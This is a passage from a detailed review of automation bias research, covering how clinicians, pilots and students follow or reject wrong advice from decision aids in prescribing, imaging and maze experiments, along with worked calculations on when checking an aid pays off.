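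| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | 9 readers | Mark on a harmless feature | Any rating above "unremarkable" | 37%, 40% and 37% without AI | 77%, 53% and 37%, from least to most experienced |
| Study described by Schwartz and colleagues | Clinicians | Wrong computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation | Accepting it | None reported | About 25% |
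| Goddard and colleagues, 2014 | Clinicians | Wrong prescribing advice | Changing a right answer to a wrong one | Own answer before the advice | 5.2% of all cases |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology staff | AI estimate on the wrong side of 25% | Changing a right answer to a wrong one | Own answer two weeks earlier | 7% of all cases |

The same behaviour can produce nearly any of these figures. Suppose reviewers make 400 decisions with an aid that is wrong in 100 of them. In 30 of the 100, the reviewer would have made the same mistake alone. In the other 70, the reviewer would have been right alone, but the aid's advice changes 28 of those answers to wrong ones. Suppose also that nobody who was already wrong becomes right.

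| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers when the aid was wrong | (30 + 28) / 100 | 58% |
| Right answers that wrong advice overturned | 28 / 70 | 40% |
| Excess over the unaided error rate | 58% − 30% | 28 points |
| Harmful switches as a share of all decisions | 28 / 400 | 7% |

The last measure depends on how often the aid is wrong. If Goddard and colleagues' simulated advice had been wrong in half the cases, a figure of 5.2% would mean that clinicians switched to about 10% of the wrong recommendations. If it had been wrong in one case in ten, they would have switched to 52% of them. A low share of all decisions may therefore be due to an accurate aid as much as to careful users. In the pathology experiment, the model was probably wrong on no more than half the images. On that assumption, participants abandoned a right answer in at least 14% of the cases where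 the AI was wrong.

Counting every wrong final answer overstates how often people follow the aid, because it includes mistakes they would have made on their own. Counting only answers that match the aid's wrong suggestion reduces this problem only a little. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* uses this second method for radiology residents who received wrong interpretations of breast images. The method excludes residents who made a different error, but still includes any who would have chosen the same wrong answer without the aid.

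Part of the gap must also come from real differences in behaviour. The clinicians in Goddard and colleagues' study wrote a prescription before they saw any advice, and people may defend an answer they have already given. The pilots and Dratsch's radiologists had no earlier answer to defend, and the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Clinicians reading an electrocardiogram can check the automated diagnosis against the tracing, which may be why they did not follow most of the wrong diagnoses.

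Another figure often cited in this literature is that wrong advice raises the likelihood of an incorrect clinical decision by 26%. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, attribute it to Lyell and Coiera's review, while Patient Safety Solutions attributes it to Goddard and colleagues' 2014 experiment. If the figure is a relative increase, wrong advice would raise an unaided error rate of 20% to only about 25%. It does not mean that people follow 26% of wrong recommendations.

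### Does expertise protect people?

People with more expertise in the task usually follow incorrect recommendations less often. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists misrated 55% of the images with wrong suggestions, compared with 80% for inexperienced ones, and the very experienced aneurysm readers showed no effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* extends the analysis of the pathology experiment and links both professional experience and confidence in one's unaided estimates to less reliance on the AI. It also cites Dreiseitl and Binder, who found that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a decision aid contradicted it.

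Confidence after seeing the advice is a worse guide. In the pathology experiment, people who felt surer of their aided estimates had relied on the AI more. Agreeing with the AI may have reassured them, since people tend to become more confident when several sources agree. A reviewer who accepts a wrong comment might therefore feel surer of the result than one who rejects it.

The pilots are the main exception, because they were professionals and virtually all of them obeyed the false fire alert. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Similarly, the strongest mammogram readers had the largest drop in detection of hard cancers that the software usually failed to mark.

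One possible explanation is that experience with the task and experience with the aid have different effects. People who have read scans for years are better at recognising a harmless blood vessel, which helps when the AI marks one, but people who have worked for years with a reliable alarm have learned that it is nearly always right. Matthew Grissinger of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices makes a similar point in the article that Patient Safety Solutions discusses. He says experience can make people surer of their own decisions, but can also lead them to set aside their instincts in favour of a technology they have come to trust. None of these experiments varied skill at the task and familiarity with the aid separately, so the explanation remains untested.

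### Rejecting correct advice

People also err by rejecting correct advice. Jovchevski and colleagues note that research on automation bias seldom discusses this error, which other researchers study under the name algorithm aversion. They cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), who found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it outperformed human judgement.

Readers in the mammogram experiment rejected the suggestion, and so gave a wrong rating, for 18% to 20% of the images where it was correct. Very experienced readers rejected many more of the wrong suggestions than inexperienced readers did, but no more of the correct ones (17.7% against 20.3%). They were therefore better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, not just more sceptical.

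Whether readers make more errors after wrong suggestions or after correct ones depends on how often the aid is wrong. In the experiment it was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and at that rate very experienced readers would make about 6.5 errors after wrong suggestions and 5 after correct ones. If the aid were wrong in only 5 of 100 cases and readers behaved the same way, they would make about 3 errors after wrong suggestions and 17 after correct ones. Readers would probably trust such an aid more, which would change both numbers, but telling them to be more suspicious could easily increase the total number of errors.

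Rosbach and colleagues' participants were also reluctant to follow the AI. They rarely moved their estimates across the 25% line to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, so the researchers suggested that automation bias may not be the main bias in AI-assisted diagnosis. This is compatible with the average reliance of about 0.5, because a person can move a long way towards the AI's number without crossing the line. Rosbach and colleagues also cite research on advice in which people typically move only about 30% of the way towards an outside opinion, although moving halfway would generally be reasonable if the advice is well intentioned and independent of their own estimate.

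## Do more complex tasks produce more of these errors?

Complexity has a clearer effect on how well people monitor automation than on automation bias. In flight simulations, people miss more automation failures when they have other tasks at the same time or when the display is harder to read. Lyell and colleagues compared students prescribing with and without an aid at two levels of complexity. Wrong output from the aid added no more errors in complex scenarios than in simple ones. That result is weaker than it looks, because students without alerts found the dangerous medicine almost as often in complex scenarios as in simple ones.

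### Tasks that compete for attention

People expect complexity to matter because of the idea that attention is limited. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency appears when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. For example, someone steering a simulated aircraft by hand has to look away from the steering to check the automation. If the automation has been working, they usually find nothing wrong, so they come to give that attention to the steering instead. Parasuraman and Manzey thought that automation bias depends on similar processes. If so, a more complex task should lead to more errors, because it leaves less attention for checking the aid.

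*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an early experiment behind this account. Forty people each flew four half-hour sessions on a desktop flight simulator. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

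After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine detected substantially fewer of its failures than those with the changing one. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel management, leaving only the systems to watch, participants detected failures very efficiently and the routine's reliability made no difference. The difference between the groups therefore depended heavily on the extra tasks. Trust in a good aid can't be the whole explanation, because the constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor. People may have less reason to keep looking at a routine that never changes.

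Adding a second task is different from making one task more complex. A doctor who prescribes eight medicines for a patient has more to combine than one who prescribes three, but doesn't have a second task, such as holding a joystick steady. The mammogram readers looked at one film at a time and still missed more unmarked cancers with the software than without it. They are a counterexample to what Lyell and colleagues describe as the prevailing view in human-factors research, that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. So it makes sense to ask whether complexity within a single task also has an effect.

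### The prescribing experiment

Lyell and colleagues tested this with 120 medical students, whose average age was 24. Only seven had any training in electronic prescribing systems. In each scenario, students read a short history of a hypothetical patient and entered a list of requested medicines into a simulated prescribing system. One medicine on every list was dangerous for that patient, and students had to prescribe the others, which were safe. A clinical pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one scenario, serious in five and significant in three.

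Each student prescribed for nine patients, one for every combination of three kinds of aid and three kinds of task. The aid gave a correct alert about the dangerous medicine, gave a false alert about a safe medicine and no alert about the dangerous one, or was switched off. The task was simple (six pieces of information, including three medicines), simple with an interruption, or complex (17 pieces of information, including eight medicines). The researchers randomised the order of the scenarios and which kind of aid a student had in each.

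An alert appeared as soon as a student entered the medicine that triggered it. The student then had to remove the medicine or give a reason for keeping it. Students could check a standard Australian drug reference throughout, and knew that it took precedence over an alert if the two conflicted. The instructions described the alerts as highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told students to always double-check them.

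| Task | Missed the dangerous medicine: no alerts | Missed it: correct alert | Missed it: aid silent | Withheld the safe medicine: no alerts | Withheld it: false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |
| All | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% | 7.4% | 64.3% |

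Automation bias is clear in every row of the table. In simple scenarios, for example, omission errors rose from 45.8% without the aid to 79.2% when the aid was present but gave no alert.

To see whether complexity made the bias worse, we have to compare the excess error rates, because a complex task may cause errors of its own. The effect of complexity on the bias is the excess in complex scenarios minus the excess in simple ones:

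Omission: (75.0 − 48.3) − (79.2 − 45.8) ≈ −7 points

Commission: (64.2 − 12.5) − (69.2 − 3.3) ≈ −14 points

Both figures are negative, so wrong output added fewer errors in complex scenarios than in simple ones. Lyell and colleagues did not test these two differences for statistical significance. They compared the error rates with wrong output between simple and complex scenarios, and neither the 4.2-point fall in omission errors nor the 5-point fall in commission errors was significant. They concluded that complexity had no effect on automation bias.

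Most of the 14-point figure for commission comes from the students without alerts. They withheld the safe medicine in 12.5% of complex scenarios and 3.3% of simple ones, the only significant effect of complexity in the experiment (p = 0.007). Some of those students may have forgotten to enter one of the eight medicines, which would count as withholding it. The rate also rose among students who received correct alerts, from 4.2% in simple scenarios to 10% in complex ones, although no alert had warned them about the safe medicine. The 14-point figure is therefore not good evidence that complexity protects people against false alerts.

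### How much weight can the null result bear?

Students without alerts missed the dangerous medicine in 48.3% of complex scenarios and 45.8% of simple ones, a difference well within what chance could produce. The complex scenarios may therefore not have made the medicine harder to find. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that this limited their ability to assess the effect of complexity, and suggest that their two levels of complexity may have been too similar.

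The students rated the complex scenarios as significantly more demanding. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) gives median completion times of 5 minutes 25 seconds for complex scenarios and 2 minutes 45 seconds for simple ones. The students had no time limit, so they could deal with the extra information by working longer, which a junior doctor with a ward full of patients often can't do.

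The simple and complex tasks also involved different patients, with six simple scenarios and three complex ones, each with its own dangerous prescription. Randomisation makes the comparison between kinds of aid fair, because every scenario appeared with every kind of aid, but it doesn't correct for differences between the simple and complex scenarios. If the complex scenarios happened to contain better-known dangers, this would have offset the difficulty of the longer list. With only three complex scenarios, one easy danger could noticeably change the result.

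Adding information to the lists may also have done little to make the danger harder to recognise. Each list contained one dangerous medicine, regardless of length. A student who already knows that the medicine is unsafe with a certain condition may spot the combination among 17 facts nearly as easily as among six, while a student who doesn't know may miss it in both lists. Lyell and colleagues suggest that future experiments could vary how familiar the medicines are, from common ones to rarely prescribed ones. That would change how hard the danger is to recognise.

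The experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect. The researchers chose 120 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 points or more between wrong alerts and no alerts. They then lowered that chance by adopting a stricter significance threshold, because they were testing five hypotheses. They would probably have missed an effect of ten points. A rough calculation, which treats the four omission rates as if they came from separate groups of students, puts the 95% confidence interval for the −7 points at about −23 to +10, so complexity could have increased the bias somewhat. There was also limited room for an increase, since students with a silent aid already missed 79% of the dangers in simple scenarios.

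Another limitation is that whenever the aid missed a danger, it also raised a false alert about another medicine, so the students never saw a report without alerts for a patient with a real problem. The false alert could have increased omission errors. When the aid worked correctly, it raised exactly one alert per patient, so a student who had dealt with one alert might well have assumed that the problem was solved. But the false alert could also have reduced omission errors, because a student who looked it up and found it was wrong had reason to distrust the aid and check the other medicines. We can't tell which effect was larger, so the omission rate for a report without alerts could be higher or lower than the 77.8% found when the aid flagged the wrong medicine.

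The result is evidence against a large effect of list length on automation bias when people have one task and plenty of time. It provides much less evidence about the effect of complexity that makes the problem itself harder to recognise.

### Interruptions

Lyell and colleagues also interrupted students once in each of three simple scenarios. While a student was reading the drug reference, a separate problem appeared, which they had to solve before continuing. Solving it meant finding three pieces of information, remembering them and using them to calculate a dose.

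The interruption barely changed omission errors when the aid was wrong (0.1 points). Commission errors fell by 9.7 points and omission errors without alerts rose by 8.9 points, but both changes could easily have arisen by chance. Magrabi and colleagues also detected no effect in an earlier prescribing experiment (2010).

The screen may have made it easy for students to resume their orders after the dose calculation, because partly completed orders stayed visible. The students were also in no hurry. Lyell and colleagues think that more demanding competing work in a real clinic might have led to a different result.

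Students were also interrupted only if they opened the drug reference. In 36 of the 120 scenarios without alerts, the student never triggered the interruption, and the researchers left those scenarios out of the analysis. The comparison therefore excludes cases where students looked nothing up, which is probably where careless mistakes are most likely.

None of this contradicts the flight experiments, because an interruption stops the work only briefly, whereas steering by hand requires attention the whole time. For a reviewer, taking a phone call between two files is an interruption, while following a meeting and reading files at the same time is multitasking. The evidence that multitasking reduces monitoring is much better than the evidence that interruptions do.

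### Load imposed and effort spent

In 2018, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera published a further analysis of the same experiment to test whether high cognitive load causes automation bias. Students who made omission errors by missing dangerous medicines had significantly lower cognitive load than those who did not, the opposite of what would be expected if high load caused these errors. Cognitive load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who did not.

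Separating the load a task imposes from the effort a person puts in makes the finding easier to understand. If two students prescribe for the same complex patient, one might compare the eight medicines with each other and with the nine other facts, and find the work hard, while the other types in eight orders and finds it easy. The scenario imposed the same load on both, but the second student made less effort and was more likely to miss the danger. A measure of mental effort will therefore reflect both how hard the task was and how carefully people worked.

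Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera interpret this result as a sign that people who make omission errors put too little thought into the task. This fits the idea in psychology that people are "cognitive misers" who prefer a quick, adequate answer to a slow, accurate one. According to *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, students who made errors without any alerts showed the same pattern more weakly. People can therefore save effort in this way without an automated aid, although an aid makes it easy.

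The correlation has at least one other explanation. The students who caught the error may have spent more effort because they caught it, since they then had to look up the medicine, decide whether the danger was real and think about what to leave out. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to measure effort before students reach the dangerous medicine, or change their effort directly, for instance by paying for accuracy.

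Students found the complex scenarios more demanding but did not miss more of the dangerous medicines in them. This is evidence against another possible explanation for low effort, that people who feel overloaded give up.

This differs from the mechanism in the flight simulators, where a second task competed for attention. The prescribing students had no other task to spend the saved effort on. Even in Skitka's simulated cockpit, which had a competing task, students with an aid tracked the moving circle no better than those without one. People may stop checking an aid because something else needs their attention or because checking seems unnecessary. Reducing the workload would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

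### Other experiments that varied complexity or difficulty

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) provides the best evidence that complexity matters. Participants steered a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring displays for failures. According to Lyell and colleagues, the simpler displays were gauges with the danger zones marked on them. The more complex displays showed raw numbers, and participants had to remember the critical values for four types of measurement. Participants detected fewer failures on the more complex displays.

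Part of that difference would exist without any automation, since comparing a number with a remembered limit is harder than seeing a needle in a red zone. To show that complexity increases the harm from automation, we would need the excess error rate on each display, not just the detection rate. The change over time is more informative. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, the dissertation on these studies, reports that performance on the demanding displays kept worsening as people gained experience with the system. Practice should make remembered limits easier to apply, so the decline suggests that people were checking less, although boredom could have contributed.

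Participants could catch a failure of the automation only by reading these flight displays, so a display that was harder to read always made the automation harder to check. In the prescribing experiment, a longer list did not make an alert harder to look up. This is another difference between the experiments, and it may explain why their results disagree.

Studies that vary difficulty, meaning how often people get a case wrong, give mixed results. In Goddard and colleagues' 2014 experiment, a panel of practitioners graded the difficulty of the prescribing scenarios. Unaided participants were significantly less accurate on difficult scenarios than on medium ones, but difficulty had no effect on commission errors. This is better evidence against an effect than the result with medical students, because the longer lists in that experiment made no real difference to unaided performance.

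The answer depends on how one counts the errors. Goddard and colleagues counted changes from a right answer to a wrong one. Clinicians get fewer hard cases right to begin with, so fewer of their answers can change in this way, and an error rate calculated over all cases can hide an effect of difficulty. Suppose clinicians working unaided get 80 of 100 medium cases and 50 of 100 difficult ones right, and wrong advice then leads them to change five right answers in each group. The error rate is 5% of all cases in both groups, but as a share of the answers that were right at first, it is 6% for medium cases and 10% for difficult ones.

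The strongest mammogram readers did worse with the software on the hardest cancers, which fits the idea that difficulty makes an aid more harmful. But the software also missed more of those cancers, so the readers may have done worse because its output was wrong more often, not because they relied on it more in hard cases.

Time pressure also imposes load. In the pathology experiment, the countdown slightly increased reliance on the AI but did not measurably increase the number of harmful switches.

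Competing tasks are the best-supported risk factor in these results, followed by displays that are hard to read while doing something else. None of these experiments varied the number of tasks and the complexity of a single task separately, each with an unaided control, so the effects of the two are hard to tell apart in the flight results.

### How good must the aid be to reduce missed problems?

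The prescribing experiment has all the rates needed to work out how many dangers an aid must flag to reduce the total number of missed ones despite automation bias. If the aid flags a share *d* of the dangerous medicines, then

omission rate with the aid = 8.3% × *d* + 77.8% × (1 − *d*)

The aid reduces omission errors if this is below the unaided rate of 49.1%, which happens when

*d* > (77.8 − 49.1) / (77.8 − 8.3) ≈ 41%

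The same calculation gives 47% for simple scenarios, 41% for complex ones and 34% for interrupted ones. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the rates, and they don't suggest that a complex task needs a better aid.

The 8.3% arose because students sometimes overrode a correct alert. They often cited the condition the medicine was meant to treat, or said that the patient already took it regularly.

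The 41% threshold holds only if people check just as much whatever the aid's detection rate, which is unlikely. Bailey and Scerbo found that people trusted automation more and monitored it less well as it became more reliable. The prescribing students saw only six patients with the aid switched on, so much of their trust probably came from being told that the alerts were highly accurate. Doctors who had used a good aid for a year might check unflagged medicines even less. If they missed, say, 95% of the dangers among those medicines, the threshold would rise to 53%.

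The threshold can't rise much further. Even if people stopped checking unflagged medicines altogether, and so missed every danger that the aid missed, it would be (100 − 49.1) / (100 − 8.3), or about 56%. If they also accepted every correct alert, they would miss only what the aid missed, so the aid would help if it found more than the 50.9% of dangers that people find on their own.

| Share of dangers the aid flags | Missed if people check as the students did | Missed if people check nothing unflagged |
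|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 54% |
| 70% | 29% | 36% |
| 90% | 15% | 17% |

With no aid, students missed 49% of the dangers. Complete reliance therefore does little harm if the aid flags 90% of dangers, but if it flags only half, an aid that could have helped slightly makes students miss more than they would without it. The harm comes mainly from mediocre aids that people believe are excellent. The experiment was close to this case, because the instructions described the aid as highly accurate, but it flagged the danger for only half of the patients for whom it was switched on.

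Distrust would move the threshold the other way. If people check as carefully when an aid is silent as they do without one, they miss 49.1% of the dangers it doesn't flag, so any aid whose alerts they usually heed reduces the total missed. But people who distrust an aid may also override more of its correct alerts and so lose part of the benefit.

The calculation covers only omission errors. A false alert raised the chance that a student would withhold a safe medicine by 56.9 percentage points, so every 100 false alerts led to about 57 extra wrongly withheld medicines. If users check as the students did, an aid that flags 90% of dangers prevents about 34 omission errors per 100 patients. About 60 false alerts would cause the same number of commission errors. The aid in the experiment gave a false alert for half of its patients. For every 100 patients, it prevented about six omission errors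 and caused about 28 commission errors, so it caused more errors than it prevented. Counting errors is a crude way to compare harm, because some of the missed medicines could have killed the patient, while the harm from withholding a safe medicine depends on how much the patient needed it.

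## Does it matter how hard the automated output is to check?

It probably does. In the most direct experiments, people solving hard mazes accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the aid also showed its route in a form they could check at a glance. Earlier research on automation also suggests that difficulty matters, but most of it compares different tasks, so it can't establish that the difficulty of checking caused the errors.

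### Bias in people with only one task

Lyell and Coiera searched nine databases for studies from 1983 to 2015. Of the 890 papers they found, 40 qualified, only six in health care. To qualify, a study had to involve people who made errors while working with automation, and who could have checked its output and done the task by hand. For each task, the reviewers noted whether participants had other work at the same time and rated how complex it was to verify the automation's output.

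*Bias through Verifiability* (Hondrich and Ruschemeier, 2023) reports that verification complexity in the review meant the number of steps needed to check the output. A step could be acquiring information, transforming it, interpreting it or using it. For example, to check an alert that a dose is too high for a patient with weak kidneys, a doctor might look up the limit, convert a blood test into the measure that the limit uses, and compare the two. Reading a gauge with a marked red zone takes one look. The number of steps is only a rough guide to effort, because a glance at a number counts as much as a difficult judgement.

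Like the mammogram studies, Lyell and Coiera's review found automation bias in single tasks, which contradicts the view that it requires several tasks at once. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis (working out what is wrong from several pieces of evidence) rather than monitoring (watching for a change), and checking the aid was complex.

This pattern doesn't show that complex checking causes the bias. Experiments on diagnosis and on monitoring may differ in their participants, the accuracy of the aid and what counted as an error. Few of the studies tested the bias against a control, so harder evidence alone could account for some of the errors. The review also excluded experiments in which people easily checked an aid's output and made no errors, so it can't show how often easy checking protects people.

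Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias appears to be associated with cognitive load, and suggested reducing it. They later found that students who missed dangerous medicines had lower cognitive load, which complicates this advice. The two results are compatible if demanding checks lead people to put in less effort, but neither study tested that directly.

### A model of when checking pays

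A hard check can lead to errors in two ways: people may skip it, or they may do it and still not find the mistake. A simple model, which generalises the earlier calculation about searching after a clean report, covers both. Suppose that a person checks the aid's output only when

*p* · *q* · *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the aid is wrong, *q* is the chance that the check reveals the error if there is one, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it, and *c* is the cost of the check in the same units as *L*. Dividing both sides by *qL* shows how often the aid has to be wrong for checking to be worthwhile: *p* must be above *c*/(*qL*).

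Suppose a code reviewer receives a warning from an automated check, and accepting a false warning leads to 60 minutes of needless repair work. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Check | Cost (*c*) | Chance of revealing an error (*q*) | Worth doing if the aid is wrong more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and conclusive | 2 minutes | 90% | 3.7% |
| Quick but inconclusive | 2 minutes | 50% | 6.7% |
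| Slow but conclusive | 15 minutes | 90% | 28% |
| Slow and inconclusive | 15 minutes | 50% | 50% |

If 10% of the aid's warnings are false, the reviewer does both quick checks and skips both slow ones. The reviewer then accepts 10% of the false warnings when the check is quick and conclusive, and all of them when it is slow and inconclusive. Doing the slow and inconclusive check every time would still leave the reviewer accepting half of the false warnings. If accepting a false warning wasted ten hours instead of one, that check would be worthwhile whenever more than 5% of the aid's warnings were false.

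The model can be useful even if nobody does this arithmetic consciously, but it leaves some things out. People may misjudge how often the aid is wrong, or check only part of its output. They may also ignore the aid and do the whole task themselves, which makes sense when the task is easy.

In the same spirit as the model, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes judging reliance on AI by whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better, not by how the individual case turned out. Someone who is right 60% of the time and unsure of the answer should accept the advice of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. A separate problem arises when the reviewer has to do the work of checking but somebody else bears the loss from an error. The reviewer may then sensibly skip a check that their employer would want.

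### What the prescribing students looked up

In the prescribing experiment with medical students, the simulated system logged every drug reference entry that a student opened and how long the student viewed it. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* reports that students opened at least one entry in 64.7% of the scenarios without interruptions. In these scenarios, 11 of the 120 students never opened an entry, and 34 opened at least one every time.

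| Scenarios | Share of task time spent viewing references |
|---|---|
| No aid | 34% |
| Correct aid | 18.2% |
| Incorrect aid | 26.6% |
| Simple | 33.6% |
| Complex | 19.5% |

These estimates come from a statistical model of 366 scenarios in which the student opened a reference and the timings were usable. They exclude scenarios in which the student looked nothing up, so they don't measure whether the aid made students less likely to check at all.

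Students spent less time on references with a correct aid than with an incorrect one. After a correct alert, they may have known what to look for and confirmed it quickly in the entry. After a false alert, they would have had to read through the entry to find that it did not support the warning.

The log also recorded whether students opened the entry for the dangerous medicine. Significantly fewer did so when the aid did not flag the medicine than when they had no aid. When the aid correctly flagged it, there was no significant difference from having no aid. This is close to automation bias as Mosier and Skitka define it.

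The lower share of time spent reading in complex scenarios is harder to interpret, because typing eight orders takes longer than typing three. Multiplying each share by the median completion time for those scenarios gives a rough estimate of about 55 seconds of reading in simple scenarios and 63 in complex ones, or 18 and 8 seconds per listed medicine. Students therefore seem to have read for only slightly longer when they had much more to check.

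Even so, they opened the entry for the dangerous medicine about as often in complex scenarios as in simple ones. Perhaps they looked up the medicines that already seemed suspicious instead of working down the list. If so, five extra harmless medicines would have made little difference, which could help explain why complexity did not increase omission errors.

Students who did not open the relevant entry generally made more errors, although the difference was not significant in simple scenarios without an aid. Students who made omission errors also spent slightly less of their time on references than those who did not (24.7% against 28.4%). When the aid was incorrect, students who followed the false alert spent 23.6% of their time on references, against 29.7% for those who did not follow it.

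The researchers think reduced checking very likely caused errors. But students chose which entries to open, and a student who already suspects a medicine is more likely both to look it up and to leave it out. The correlation therefore probably overstates how many errors students would avoid if they all opened the right entry.

### Looking without seeing

Many students opened the right entry and still made the error. With an incorrect aid, 46% missed the dangerous medicine despite opening the entry that described the danger, compared with 35% without an aid. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* is slightly unclear about whether these are percentages of all students or only of those who opened the entry, but the second reading is more natural. On that reading, at most about 42% of students can have opened the entry when the aid gave no warning. A higher share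 would have put the overall omission rate below the reported 77%, even if everyone who didn't open the entry missed the danger.

The same thing happened with false alerts. Of the students who looked up the medicine that the aid had wrongly flagged, 45.9% withheld it, even though its reference entry contradicted the alert and they had been told to trust the reference over the aid.

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain sight because one's attention is elsewhere. Manzey and colleagues, whose work the log analysis cites, suggest that an aid can lead people to think less about the information they use to check it. A student who expects nothing alarming in an entry may read "avoid in severe kidney disease" without connecting it to the blood test in the patient's history, and the log would record this as a check.

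The 35% figure for students without an aid shows that much of this is unrelated to automation. Some may have opened the entry just to find the usual dose. Others may have misunderstood the warning, or understood it and judged the risk acceptable. The 11-point difference between the two figures is a better measure of the aid's effect, but it may be too low, because students who looked up a medicine that the aid had not flagged were probably more careful or suspicious than average, and we would expect them to miss fewer dangers.

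In the model's terms, opening the right entry had a *q* of about 65% without an aid and 54% when the aid was silent. So even an accurate reference one click away was a fairly unreliable check for these students.

### Mazes with an answer that is easy to check

The prescribing experiment did not vary how hard it was to check one alert. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) varied the difficulty of checking in five online studies with 731 participants. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits and had to say which one the starting point led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. People working alone in pilot tests had been right 83.5% of the time, so neither they nor the AI was clearly more accurate.

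Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the route to it, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as a list of written directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. The highlighted line therefore let people check the suggestion without solving the maze, while the written directions contained the same information but were tedious to follow.

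Vasconcelos and colleagues measured overreliance, which they defined as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted. Accepting a wrong suggestion is a commission error in the terms used for other aids.

| What changed | Effect on acceptance of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of an easy one, with no route shown | Increase |
| Highlighted route instead of none, easy or medium maze | No clear difference |
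| Highlighted route instead of none, hard maze | Decrease |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions, medium or hard maze | Decrease |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent, hard maze | Decrease |

The easy mazes were 10 squares wide and the hard ones 50. People can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can follow a route drawn through it, so the route saves little effort. Solving a large maze takes far longer than following the route. The benefit of the route thus depended on how much effort it saved compared with doing the task unaided, which is the third option missing from the simple model.

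The researchers used the bonus to test whether the value of catching an error mattered. They paid participants $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. If participants expected one suggestion in five to be wrong, as in their practice round, a 50-cent bonus made a perfect check worth up to 10 cents, or 30 seconds of their time. A one-cent bonus made it worth about half a second. Money can't have been the only motive, because most of the studies paid no bonus for correct answers and some participants said they enjoyed the mazes.

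In an exploratory study, the researchers also made the mistake obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. Participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each, so the true acceptance rate may well be above zero. Still, the result suggests that what people see affects whether they follow an aid.

Vasconcelos and colleagues compared people who saw written directions or blue routes with participants recruited earlier, for the first study, so differences between the groups of recruits could have contributed to the results. The benefit of highlighted routes in hard mazes is better supported, because a later study with new participants found it again. The increase between easy and medium mazes is less informative about bias, because the test had no unaided control and people also make more mistakes in larger mazes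 when they work alone.

Mazes also suit this kind of help unusually well, because the rules are obvious, the stakes are low, and the simulated AI always showed a route that either proved its answer or visibly broke the rules. A real AI model may explain its answer poorly, or give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

### When do explanations help?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare useful explanations to certificates in computer science, which are solutions that anyone can check quickly, even if they took a very long time to find. Similarly, a person can quickly check a route through a maze by following it.

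Most explanations in AI research instead show what influenced the AI. Fok and Weld illustrate the difference with highlighted text. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. If an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader can't confirm the classification from the highlight, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. In that case, the highlight correctly shows why the AI chose "positive", even though the answer is wrong.

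To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies and note whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Complementary performance occurred in all five comparisons where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, but in just three of the other 24. In those three, it also occurred when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

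The match is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is a judgement. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, because an explanation could prevent many commission errors and still not achieve it if the AI alone is much more accurate than the person.

An aid that people can check easily may be useful even when it is usually wrong. In an example from Fok and Weld, a person who identifies 80% of images correctly works with an AI that identifies only 10%, but the person can always tell whether the AI is right. The person accepts its correct answers and does the rest alone, reaching 10% + 90% × 80% = 82%. The calculation does not include the time spent checking. The person would have to check 100 suggestions to gain two correct answers, which would be worthwhile only if each check took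 almost no time.

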